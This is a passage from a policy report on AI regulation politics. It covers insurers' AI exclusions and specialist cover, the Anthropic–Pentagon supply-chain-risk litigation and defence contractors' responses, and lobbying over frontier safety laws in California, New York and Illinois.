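Real claims will be less clear, because employees edit what AI drafts, and American courts often read "arising out of" broadly. The insurance broker Gallagher warns builders in *What construction companies should know* that generative AI is already part of their estimating, scheduling and safety tools, so the gaps in their cover may not be obvious. If a foreman follows a safety plan that an AI tool drafted and a worker from another firm is hurt, the insurer might argue that the injury arose out of the tool.

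Nobody seems to have counted how many policies now contain these exclusions. A lawyer in Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* sees the forms as an important step towards defining, pricing and managing AI risk, and the article reports that insurers have gone from "discussing to implementing" exclusions. According to MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026*, many small business owners don't know their policies may have changed. Meanwhile, Verisk has been adding generative AI to its own products. Its *Core Lines 2025 Year In Review Report* announces a generative AI feature in its manuals for general liability, the same line of insurance the exclusions apply to.

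### Policies that cover AI

Some insurers sell the AI cover that others are removing from their policies. In April, Lerner (2026) reported in *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* that the first notices of policies expressly covering AI had begun to appear.

The terms of AI insurance can be narrow. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover through underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It tests a customer's AI system first, and the policy can pay if the system later does worse than it did in the test. If a chatbot got 95% of its answers right in the test but only 85% some months later, the customer could claim for losses that the decline caused. A customer whose chatbot was 85% accurate from the start would have no such claim, even if the chatbot did just as much damage.

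The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. The audit matters more for safety than the payout because it gives a company a commercial reason to let outsiders test its system. Selling both gives the business some reason to pass paying customers, but lax audits would also cost the insurers behind it money.

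Colorado's new law may increase demand for insurance against AI discrimination liability. It voids contract clauses that make a company's AI supplier or customer pay for the company's own discrimination, but it expressly lets companies insure themselves against that liability.

### The case for insurers as regulators

Suppose a small company's AI product has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million claim, and better testing would halve that chance for $60,000 a year. The testing would prevent $100,000 of expected harm a year, more than it costs. But if the company has only $1 million to lose, the testing saves it just $10,000 a year, so the company won't pay for it. An insurer that covered the full claim could charge about $100,000 less a year if the company tested its product, which would give the company a good reason to do it.

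*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that insurers can influence developers through prices, the standards they set before agreeing to cover someone, and carefully written exclusions, and that this would make "safety-washing", or pretending to be safe, less attractive. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) goes much further. It proposes a measurable risk score for AI systems and expects insurers to refuse cover to systems without certification, which would make those systems "uninsurable, and therefore commercially unusable". Insurers would then do more than regulators to keep dangerous systems off the market.

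The stronger claim assumes that companies can't operate without insurance, but many can unless a law or a large customer requires it. The small company in the example expects to lose only $20,000 a year if it goes uninsured, so it would be unlikely to pay a premium of $200,000 or more by choice. Compulsory insurance would solve this, but insurers don't always welcome a mandate. A Colorado bill in the same 2024 session would have required gun owners to carry liability insurance. Hall & Evans lobbied against it, even though many insurers already sold such cover, because they thought the notices it required were too burdensome. The bill died after Governor Polis expressed concerns. This is one bill on another subject, but any law requiring AI companies to buy insurance would probably put duties on insurers too.

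### Why pricing may not work

An insurer can offer a discount for testing only if it knows roughly how much testing reduces the risk. By the time car insurers went to court over airbags, they had paid for many crashes. AI insurers have few claims to learn from, and developers keep changing the product. This problem may shrink for common, moderate losses. *AI Governance through Markets* argues that cyber insurance has already led to better risk analysis, even though the market is young. But insurers can't wait for several catastrophes to happen before estimating what one would cost.

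Losses from AI may also happen at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect about ten a year, and a $20 million reserve would be enough in almost any year. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, with a 1% chance each year that a flaw in it harms all their customers at once. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but in the bad year the insurer owes $1 billion, and its reserve covers 2% of that.

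Insurers can pass some of this risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster happens. Some of these bonds pay out when a measurement crosses a set threshold, regardless of the actual losses. *AI Governance through Markets* uses the 2024 CrowdStrike incident, in which a faulty software update crashed millions of computers, to show how much payouts can differ from losses.

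Even an insurer with enough money to pay its claims has limited reason to prevent disasters, because its policies cap what it pays. Suppose it covers a frontier developer for up to $50 million, and there is a 1% chance each year that the developer's model causes $10 billion of damage. A safety measure that halves the chance is worth $50 million a year to the public but only $250,000 to the insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies the idea to frontier AI, points out that governments have often stepped in to cover catastrophes. But if the government covered everything above $50 million, the insurer would have no more reason to prevent the damage than before.

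*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines whether the conditions for insurers to act as regulators exist and concludes that the approach is "no panacea". Insurers care about harms that somebody can sue over, so they have little reason to prevent harm that is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or can't be traced to one company. The article suggests that prediction markets might one day help a government set premiums for catastrophic risks, but says the idea needs a lot more work.

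Insurers also lobby to limit damages in lawsuits. In 2024, trial lawyers in Colorado were preparing ballot measures to abolish the state's limits on damages for pain and suffering. Insurers and business groups negotiated a compromise that raised the limit in general liability cases from about $730,000 to $1.5 million and ended the push to abolish it. Limits like this help insurers by making claims smaller and easier to predict, but they also reduce how much an insurer can save by making an AI company more careful.

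Insurers can avoid all of these difficulties most simply by excluding AI, and the exclusion forms of 2026 make that easy. An insurer that won't cover AI has no premium to adjust and no reason to ask for an audit. Exclusion can still make customers more careful, since they then bear the losses, but this works badly for companies with little to lose. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mainly new policy wording, so there is little evidence on whether insurance has yet made any AI system safer.

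### Insurers and frontier developers

In Colorado, the case with the best evidence, insurers acted separately from the safety coalition and sought an exemption for themselves. Most of the insurers whose positions changed stopped pressing for amendments once they had it. Insurers did not back the rest of the bill, and only the mutual insurers' association registered against it.

Insurers' lobbying on Colorado's AI Act is poor evidence of what they want from frontier developers, because the act dealt with decisions about individuals. The original bill included duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they tested them and publishing a summary of their training content, but legislators dropped these before the bill passed. The lobbying records give one position for the whole bill, so they can't show whether any insurer objected to these duties. The Colorado records,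 federal filings and insurers' interest in fewer accidents are not enough to establish whether insurers support or oppose laws like California's SB 53.

Insurers have incentives to do both. Of the recent state laws, Illinois's SB 315 should interest them most, because the independent audits it requires from 2028 would provide some of the information that underwriters lack. But only an insurer that covers AI has much use for an audit. A general liability insurer can use the CG 40 47 exclusion to reduce its losses from AI without help from lawmakers, much as a film studio can use a licence. As more insurers adopt such exclusions, the industry has less reason to spend money lobbying for safer models. Companies that sell specialist AI cover do have a reason to lobby for them, but they are small and new. If they or the larger insurers want to act as private regulators, an obvious first step would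 be to ask Illinois for access to the audits.

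## What do defence contractors want from AI rules?

Colorado's insurers had to lobby for their exemption from the state's AI Act, but defence contractors seldom need to, because lawmakers usually leave military systems out of AI laws from the first draft. Contractors can therefore ignore many of the bills that worry other industries, but not the demands of their main customer, the Pentagon, which in 2026 ordered them to stop using one of the most capable AI models available.

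### Three kinds of supplier

Established weapons makers, such as Lockheed Martin, Boeing and L3Harris, mainly sell aircraft, missiles and electronics. AI can speed up their design work and improve what they sell, but it can also make a weapon fail in unforeseen ways. The courts protect them from some of the liability for such failures. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court held that people generally can't sue a contractor over a faulty military design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about. This test is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can specify precisely what the model will do.

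Newer firms such as Palantir and Anduril, which sell software and drones, have more to gain from AI than Lockheed does because AI is a large part of their product. They also have more to lose if a model supplier cuts them off. Palantir's military customers used Claude through Palantir's partnership with Anthropic, which develops the model.

Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers also sell to the military. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The military is a large customer, but it may want to use a model for things the developer thinks the model can't do safely.

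All of these firms need advanced chips or skilled engineers, and foreign rivals want both. The armed forces also depended heavily on one model. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that until recently Anthropic provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

### Outside the rules from the start

The EU's AI Act (2024) does not apply to AI systems that companies sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a navigation system to both armies and farmers must therefore comply with the act.

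Defence firms probably didn't have to ask the EU to exempt military AI. The European Commission had already left it out of its February 2020 white paper, on which Thales and others commented in that year's consultation. The Commission's 2021 draft law excluded systems made exclusively for military purposes, and national governments later widened the exclusion to cover national security. The act's preamble justifies the exclusion partly by saying that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state.

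American state laws contain similar exceptions. Colorado's 2024 AI Act exempted work done under a Defense Department contract, unless the system helped make decisions about jobs or housing. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks, but its definition of those risks excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. Legislators could have included both clauses without contractors asking for them, because the Constitution prevents states from regulating the federal government directly and a bill that ignored this would risk a lawsuit.

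These exemptions apply to military work but not to the general-purpose models that contractors buy. A developer that sells the same model to the public and the Pentagon still has to publish a safety framework in California. A contractor that builds on the model benefits from the developer's testing without having to do any of it. By Olson's reasoning, the contractor has little reason to pay lobbyists to support or oppose such a law.

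### What the filings show

Defence firms lobby on AI. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 35 AI lobbyists for Anduril in 2025, 16 for Palantir and six for L3Harris. The gap fits the idea that firms selling AI itself have more at stake. But the researchers also searched for autonomous vehicles and systems, so they would have counted an Anduril lobbyist who only asked Congress to buy more drones. Their totals don't show which issues each firm listed.

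The firms' connections are better evidence of their access to government than of their aims. Anduril's investors include 1789 Capital, which Donald Trump Jr. helps to run. Palantir received $1 billion in federal contracts in 2025, and the Pentagon has put $1 billion into L3Harris's missile business. Companies that do this much business with the government have good reason to avoid a public quarrel with it.

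### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the terms. Anthropic let defence customers use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon was using the model. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

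In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

The clause would also have helped contractors, since a firm that builds on a model would no longer have to worry about the supplier's restrictions on military use. That doesn't show contractors wanted the clause, and the court's account of the negotiations doesn't mention any of them asking for it.

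The Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the dispute was over who would decide unclear cases.

The Pentagon argued that this was a job for the government, and that a supplier able to object to a military operation might do so at the worst possible time. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said that Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time when they needed an exception. He also complained that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, after American forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro,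 Anthropic officials asked Palantir about Claude's part in the operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

Anthropic's argument was partly technical. Amodei said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. An agency might, for example, lawfully buy records on millions of people, more than its staff could ever read, and have a model read them all. "All lawful uses" might therefore allow more than Parnell's assurance suggested. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

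Both sides had a reasonable position as parties to a contract, since the Pentagon could buy from another company and Anthropic could decline to sell on the Pentagon's terms. The legal dispute began because the government did much more than switch suppliers.

### The government's measures

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would treat Claude as dangerous and declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon shut a company out of sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

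Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have stopped a firm that makes army boots from using Claude for its accounts. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the order, though Hegseth did not withdraw it.

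In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. Challenges to the two designations go to different courts, so Anthropic sued twice, and the courts disagreed.

| | First law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Second law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
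| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August 2026) | Designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (25 September 2026) |

Judge Lin, in San Francisco, held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Officials had also skipped steps that the law requires, such as telling Congress what milder measures they had considered. By then the government had accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The judge also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the designation, to say they were "very close" to a deal, which would be an unusual message to send to a suspected saboteur.

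The Washington court gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgment. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent national security work the Pentagon thought the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down during an operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

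The two judges in the majority read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with people who sabotage products by deception. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon found unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, sets out both readings in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and sides with Henderson.

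The evidence is against the Pentagon's more alarming fear, that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in military use. Uncontradicted evidence from Anthropic showed that it can't access, change or switch off a model once the military has deployed it. The Pentagon and its suppliers also test each new model before approving it. But Anthropic does train the next version, and tests could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. That worry is legitimate, though it applies equally to every AI developer. Judge Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, but one rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include Claude. So the Pentagon had some reason to want stronger powers, even if it used them badly.

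For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work, but Judge Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all ties. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that American companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

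### How contractors responded

Two days before the deadline, the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed how much they relied on Claude. A Boeing executive told Axios that the company had once sought a partnership with Anthropic and found it "somewhat reluctant to work with the defense industry" (*Pentagon takes first step toward blacklisting Anthropic*, 2026).

Lockheed said it would follow the government's direction on Anthropic's AI and expected "minimal impacts", because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models (Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). Lawyers told Reuters that contractors would probably comply with the ban even though it might fail in court (*Defense contractors, like Lockheed, seen removing Anthropic's AI after Trump ban* (2026)).

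Complying made commercial sense for contractors however the courts ruled. Suppose a contractor earns $1 billion in profit from Pentagon work and saves $20 million a year by using Claude. It should drop Claude if keeping it raises the chance of losing that work by more than 2 percentage points. Newer firms seem to have reasoned the same way. Harstrick, an investor, said that most of his companies held large defence contracts and so were "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements" (Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*).

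The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a technology trade association whose members include Nvidia, Amazon and Apple, wrote to Hegseth on 4 March that the designation could threaten the military's access to the best products (Reuters' *Exclusive-Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned'* (2026)). Four trade associations then supported Anthropic in court. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) describes cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and companies that couldn't tell whether they had to rebuild products made with Claude's help.

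The confusion arose partly because the second law is so broad. Under its regulations, a designation can apply to anything a company uses to perform a covered contract. So a contractor might have to check which of its programmers had used Claude to write code for the Pentagon, even if the finished product didn't include Claude.

The associations argued mainly about procurement rules, unclear orders and free speech. They were defending a supplier's right to negotiate without being treated as an enemy, which did not require them to decide whether Anthropic's two limits were wise. Some of their members sell to the government and might one day refuse a contract clause themselves.

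The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists no weapons maker or defence industry association among the outside groups that filed briefs. Anthropic, which wanted to limit how the military used its model, had support from former military service secretaries, civil liberties groups, employees of OpenAI and Google, and the American Federation of Teachers, which has received AI training money from the company. The government's only outside supporter was a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. The weapons makers may have filed nothing because they agreed with the Pentagon or preferred not to annoy it.

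### Chips in the defence bill

Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than six decades, which makes the bill an attractive place to attach other measures. In 2025 some members tried to use it to override state AI laws. Limits on chip exports have also become a regular part of the bargaining over the bill.

An earlier version of the bill for fiscal 2026 would have limited sales of AI chips to China. Bloomberg Government reported that lawmakers dropped those limits and that the Trump administration had recently approved such sales by Nvidia. Nvidia's lobbyists at Brownstein had reported working on semiconductor trade. The final act did restrict some American investment in Chinese AI companies.

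The same fight returned in early September 2026, when ITI asked the two Armed Services Committees to remove three export-control bills from the next defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips to China, and the Chip Security Act would require ways to verify where exported chips end up. The third was the MATCH Act. Anthropic left ITI over the request (Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026)), less than five months after ITI had backed the company in court.

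Anthropic has long presented chip controls as a matter of national security, but it also competes with Chinese developers that need those chips. ITI represents both chipmakers, which lose sales under the controls, and companies that buy chips. Like the AFL-CIO, it can't satisfy all its members, and on the controls it sided with those that wanted to sell.

Weapons makers have a stake in chip exports too, since the chips may strengthen the armed forces that their products are meant to deter. But they depend far more on the rest of the bill, which authorises the programmes they work on, so they have a reason not to risk delaying it over chips.

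### Have contractors shaped general safety laws?

Defence contractors appear to have stayed out of debates over AI rules so far. The exemptions in Europe, California and Colorado can be explained without contractors' lobbying, and nothing in the record of these laws shows a contractor providing support that a safety bill needed to pass. So there is no good case for calling them brokers.

Blocking is harder to rule out, because a private conversation with a committee chair leaves little trace. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in the drone maker Anduril, helps fund the campaign against state AI laws, but its many other AI investments would give it reason to donate even without its stake in Anduril.

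Defence contractors may be staying out of the debate mainly because the laws exempt military uses. If SB 53 had covered those uses, Lockheed and Palantir would have had a strong reason to fight it. The exemptions also mean that these laws do not regulate the uses that led to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

That leaves Congress to set limits on military AI. The Pentagon has a policy on human judgment in autonomous weapons, but a defence secretary can rewrite it, and after the Washington ruling a developer that insists on its own limits risks being shut out of defence work. A federal statute could set limits for every supplier, so no company would lose business by observing them. Contractors would probably resist tight limits on what they can sell, but the most obvious thing a sponsor could offer for their support is protection from another sudden ban on a supplier.

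## What did these groups do in the fights over state safety laws?

The state safety laws regulate frontier developers, so those companies couldn't ignore them as defence contractors could. Unions, actors and business associations also took sides. From 2024 to 2026, developers and these other groups argued over much the same clauses in California, New York and Illinois, so we can follow a clause from one bill to the next and see who asked to change it.

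### The four bills

- California's SB 1047 would have made developers of models costing more than $100 million to train test them, keep the ability to shut them down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so its fines, up to 10% of a model's computing cost and 30% for a repeat offence, never applied.
- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation.
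- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day with similar duties and the same maximum fines. It adds annual independent audits, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audits and the published safety plans don't begin until January 2028.

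### Who took which side

In California, committee staff list the groups that have registered a position on a bill. The evidence for New York and Illinois is thinner and comes from letters, press statements and testimony.

| Group | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | For: service employees, actors, food and retail workers, iron workers, state labour federation | For: service employees, iron workers, state labour federation | No known position | No known position |
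| Entertainment figures | For: more than 125 actors, directors and others | None listed | No known position | No known position |
| Business associations | Against: California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress | Against: Chamber of Progress. Against unless amended: California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet | Against: Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and others | TechNet objected to the audits |
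| Insurers | Against: an insurance-services firm and a title insurers' association | None listed | No known position | No known position |
| AI companies | Against: OpenAI, Meta. Cautiously for, after changes: Anthropic | For: Anthropic | Against: an alliance of open-source developers | For: OpenAI, Anthropic |

Union support for SB 1047 grew during the fight over the bill. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed only one union in favour, the service employees' SEIU. By the time of the veto, the sponsors' list, which *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist* reproduces, had five. The iron workers, who supported both California bills, belong to the building trades, which do not lose work because of a rule on testing models.

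Insurers hardly took part. Two insurance groups registered against SB 1047, but they were probably joining a general business position, since a trade group for road-barricade companies was listed alongside them. No film studio registered on either California bill, though some producers who work with studios signed the entertainers' letter.

### What Anthropic asked for in 2024

Anthropic trains the kind of model that SB 1047 would have covered. In July, Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee that it opposed the bill as written but would support it if legislators made all the changes it proposed. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, made many of them in August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains the new text on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

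| Anthropic's request | SB 1047 after August 2024 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with some powers moved to another agency | No such division |
| Limit the state's power to punish a developer before any harm occurs | Granted for fines, but not fully for court orders | Fines mainly for failing to publish, report or follow one's own plan |
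| Count the quality of the safety plan when deciding liability for a catastrophe | Granted | No liability clause |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | Refused | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Remove contractors from whistleblower protection | Rules for contractors eased | Contractors removed |
| Drop identity checks on cloud computing customers | Refused | No such checks |

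On five of the six points, SB 53 matches what Anthropic had wanted in SB 1047. That doesn't prove Anthropic's requests caused the changes, because trade associations were pressing for some of the same things.

Anthropic also asked legislators to exclude military and intelligence operations from the definition of critical harm, arguing that Congress should settle such questions. This documented request came from an AI developer rather than a weapons maker. SB 53's exemption for the federal government's lawful activity has much the same effect. Eighteen months after the request, the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for setting its own limits on military use.

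Anthropic and the trade associations disagreed about liability. The June version of SB 1047 required a developer to give "reasonable assurance" that its model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, thought liability should fall on the person who misused the model. Anthropic agreed that courts should not blame a laptop maker because a terrorist planned an attack on a laptop. But it argued that developers can train a model to refuse, so a developer should share liability if its inadequate safety plan contributed to a catastrophe.

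The August version came close to Anthropic's position. It replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, and made the quality of a developer's safety plan relevant to whether the developer had met that standard. SB 53 has no comparable clause, so anyone a model injures has to rely on existing law. This is closer to what the Chamber wanted than to what Anthropic had asked for.

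### Why the concessions didn't save SB 1047

Wiener got a lukewarm endorsement in return. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill was now about halfway between Anthropic's own version and the original, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company wasn't certain. The trade associations didn't change their position. On 23 August, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged a "no" vote, arguing that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair the bill.

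The changes don't seem to have won over legislators either. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, reports that the Senate passed the earlier version 32 to 1 and the softer one 29 to 9. The Assembly vote was 49 to 15, five short of the 54 needed to override a veto, so the bill depended on the governor.

Nancy Pelosi and two members of Congress from Silicon Valley asked Newsom to veto the bill, while Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked him to sign it. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times (*Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom*, 2024) that on a bill like this, much depended on "who the last person on the call was".

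Newsom's veto message criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought might give the public "a false sense of security". Hardly any of the August amendments dealt with that objection. Wiener had bargained with the companies, but the decision was Newsom's, and his stated complaint was different from theirs. Newsom later signed SB 53, which covered an even narrower group of companies, so that complaint may not have been his main one.

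### How SB 53 lost its audits

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group of academics, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener drew on the report for SB 53. In July, the Assembly's privacy committee amended the bill to require annual independent audits from 2030. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee then approved the bill by 9 votes to 0.

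The audit requirement stayed in the bill for less than two months. The 5 September version dropped it, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. It also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who finds something alarming isn't covered. The bill had changed so much that the committee heard it again on 11 September, with two witnesses per side and two minutes per witness, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

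The analysis for that hearing, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), explains the changes as a response to "opposition concerns" without naming the opponents. Published letters allow only a partial match:

- Removing contractors is what Anthropic had asked for in 2024. The Chamber went further and wanted no special whistleblower rules for the AI industry at all.
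- Technology groups had objected to the July version, which included the audits. Anthropic had worried in 2024 that badly designed audits would miss the main safety issues, but it had also suggested outside auditors as a way to keep regulation adaptable.
- Nobody's published letter asked for the higher revenue threshold. The Chamber, TechNet and another trade association argued for the reverse, that the law should also cover small companies with powerful models, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Their large members would gain from a rule that bound smaller rivals too.

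The Chamber and TechNet moved from outright opposition in 2024 to opposing SB 53 unless it changed further, and thanked Wiener for the improvements. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the amendments. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* called the endorsement a "big win" for Wiener.

SB 53 also contains something close to a side payment. It provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, and says the University of California should host it if possible. The university registered its support for the bill. Unions get three of the fourteen seats on the body that will plan the cluster, and that body's report must consider jobs for existing public employees, many of whom SEIU represents. SEIU had backed SB 1047 before these terms were settled, so CalCompute doesn't explain its support. The cluster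 depends on money the legislature had not yet appropriated.

### New York adopts California's numbers

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A coalition of trade associations and think tanks opposed it, as did a group of investors and the AI Alliance, which represents open-source developers. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, said that bills like it would "squander" the state's lead in AI.

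Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after legislative leaders promised to amend it in the new year, a customary way for New York governors to change bills. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her explanation that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". A news report, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, says that her proposed changes followed lobbying by the technology industry.

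The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90% and replaced a threshold based on training costs with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained an oversight office in its financial regulator. On the day of the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as "a positive step". The next day, the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which had campaigned for the bill, celebrated a victory over "Big Tech super PACs".

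Whether the cuts helped the bill become law or only weakened it depends on whether Hochul would have vetoed it without them. Her published explanation doesn't settle that, and a governor has good reason not to reveal it while bargaining.

### The audits come back

The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, although it required the annual independent audits that California had dropped ten months earlier. TechNet told a committee in May 2026 that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

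*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, but the Springfield Business Journal reports that New York's law requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. Illinois's audits will begin in January 2028, two years earlier than California's would have. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 had the same date but a different kind of audit. It would have required an auditor's certificate before a developer could use or release a model, whereas Illinois requires a yearly check on whether the developer has complied with the law.

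### Are frontier developers split-interest groups?

Frontier developers fit the definition in one respect, since a safety law costs them money but can also help a careful developer by binding its rivals. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers already did, and that without the bill, competition might push companies to cut back on safety. Suppose Anthropic already spends $30 million a year on safety testing and reports, and a rival spends nothing. A law that cost Anthropic another $1 million and the rival $30 million would benefit Anthropic, even if it prevented no catastrophe.

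SB 53 offers less of this benefit than the example suggests, because each developer writes its own safety plan. The rival could adopt a cheap plan and follow it fully. Anthropic raised this problem in August 2024, when it told Newsom that under a transparency law alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability, private regulators or regulation through insurance. A year later it endorsed SB 53, whose main incentive was a fine of up to $1 million.

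The argument against treating developers like unions or insurers is that developers are the source of the risk. When Colorado exempted insurers from its AI Act, the other companies the act covered kept their duties. A frontier safety law regulates only developers, so weakening it to satisfy a developer weakens the whole law. Even if developers also have split interests, a concession to them is therefore likely to set back the safety coalition more than a concession to another such group.

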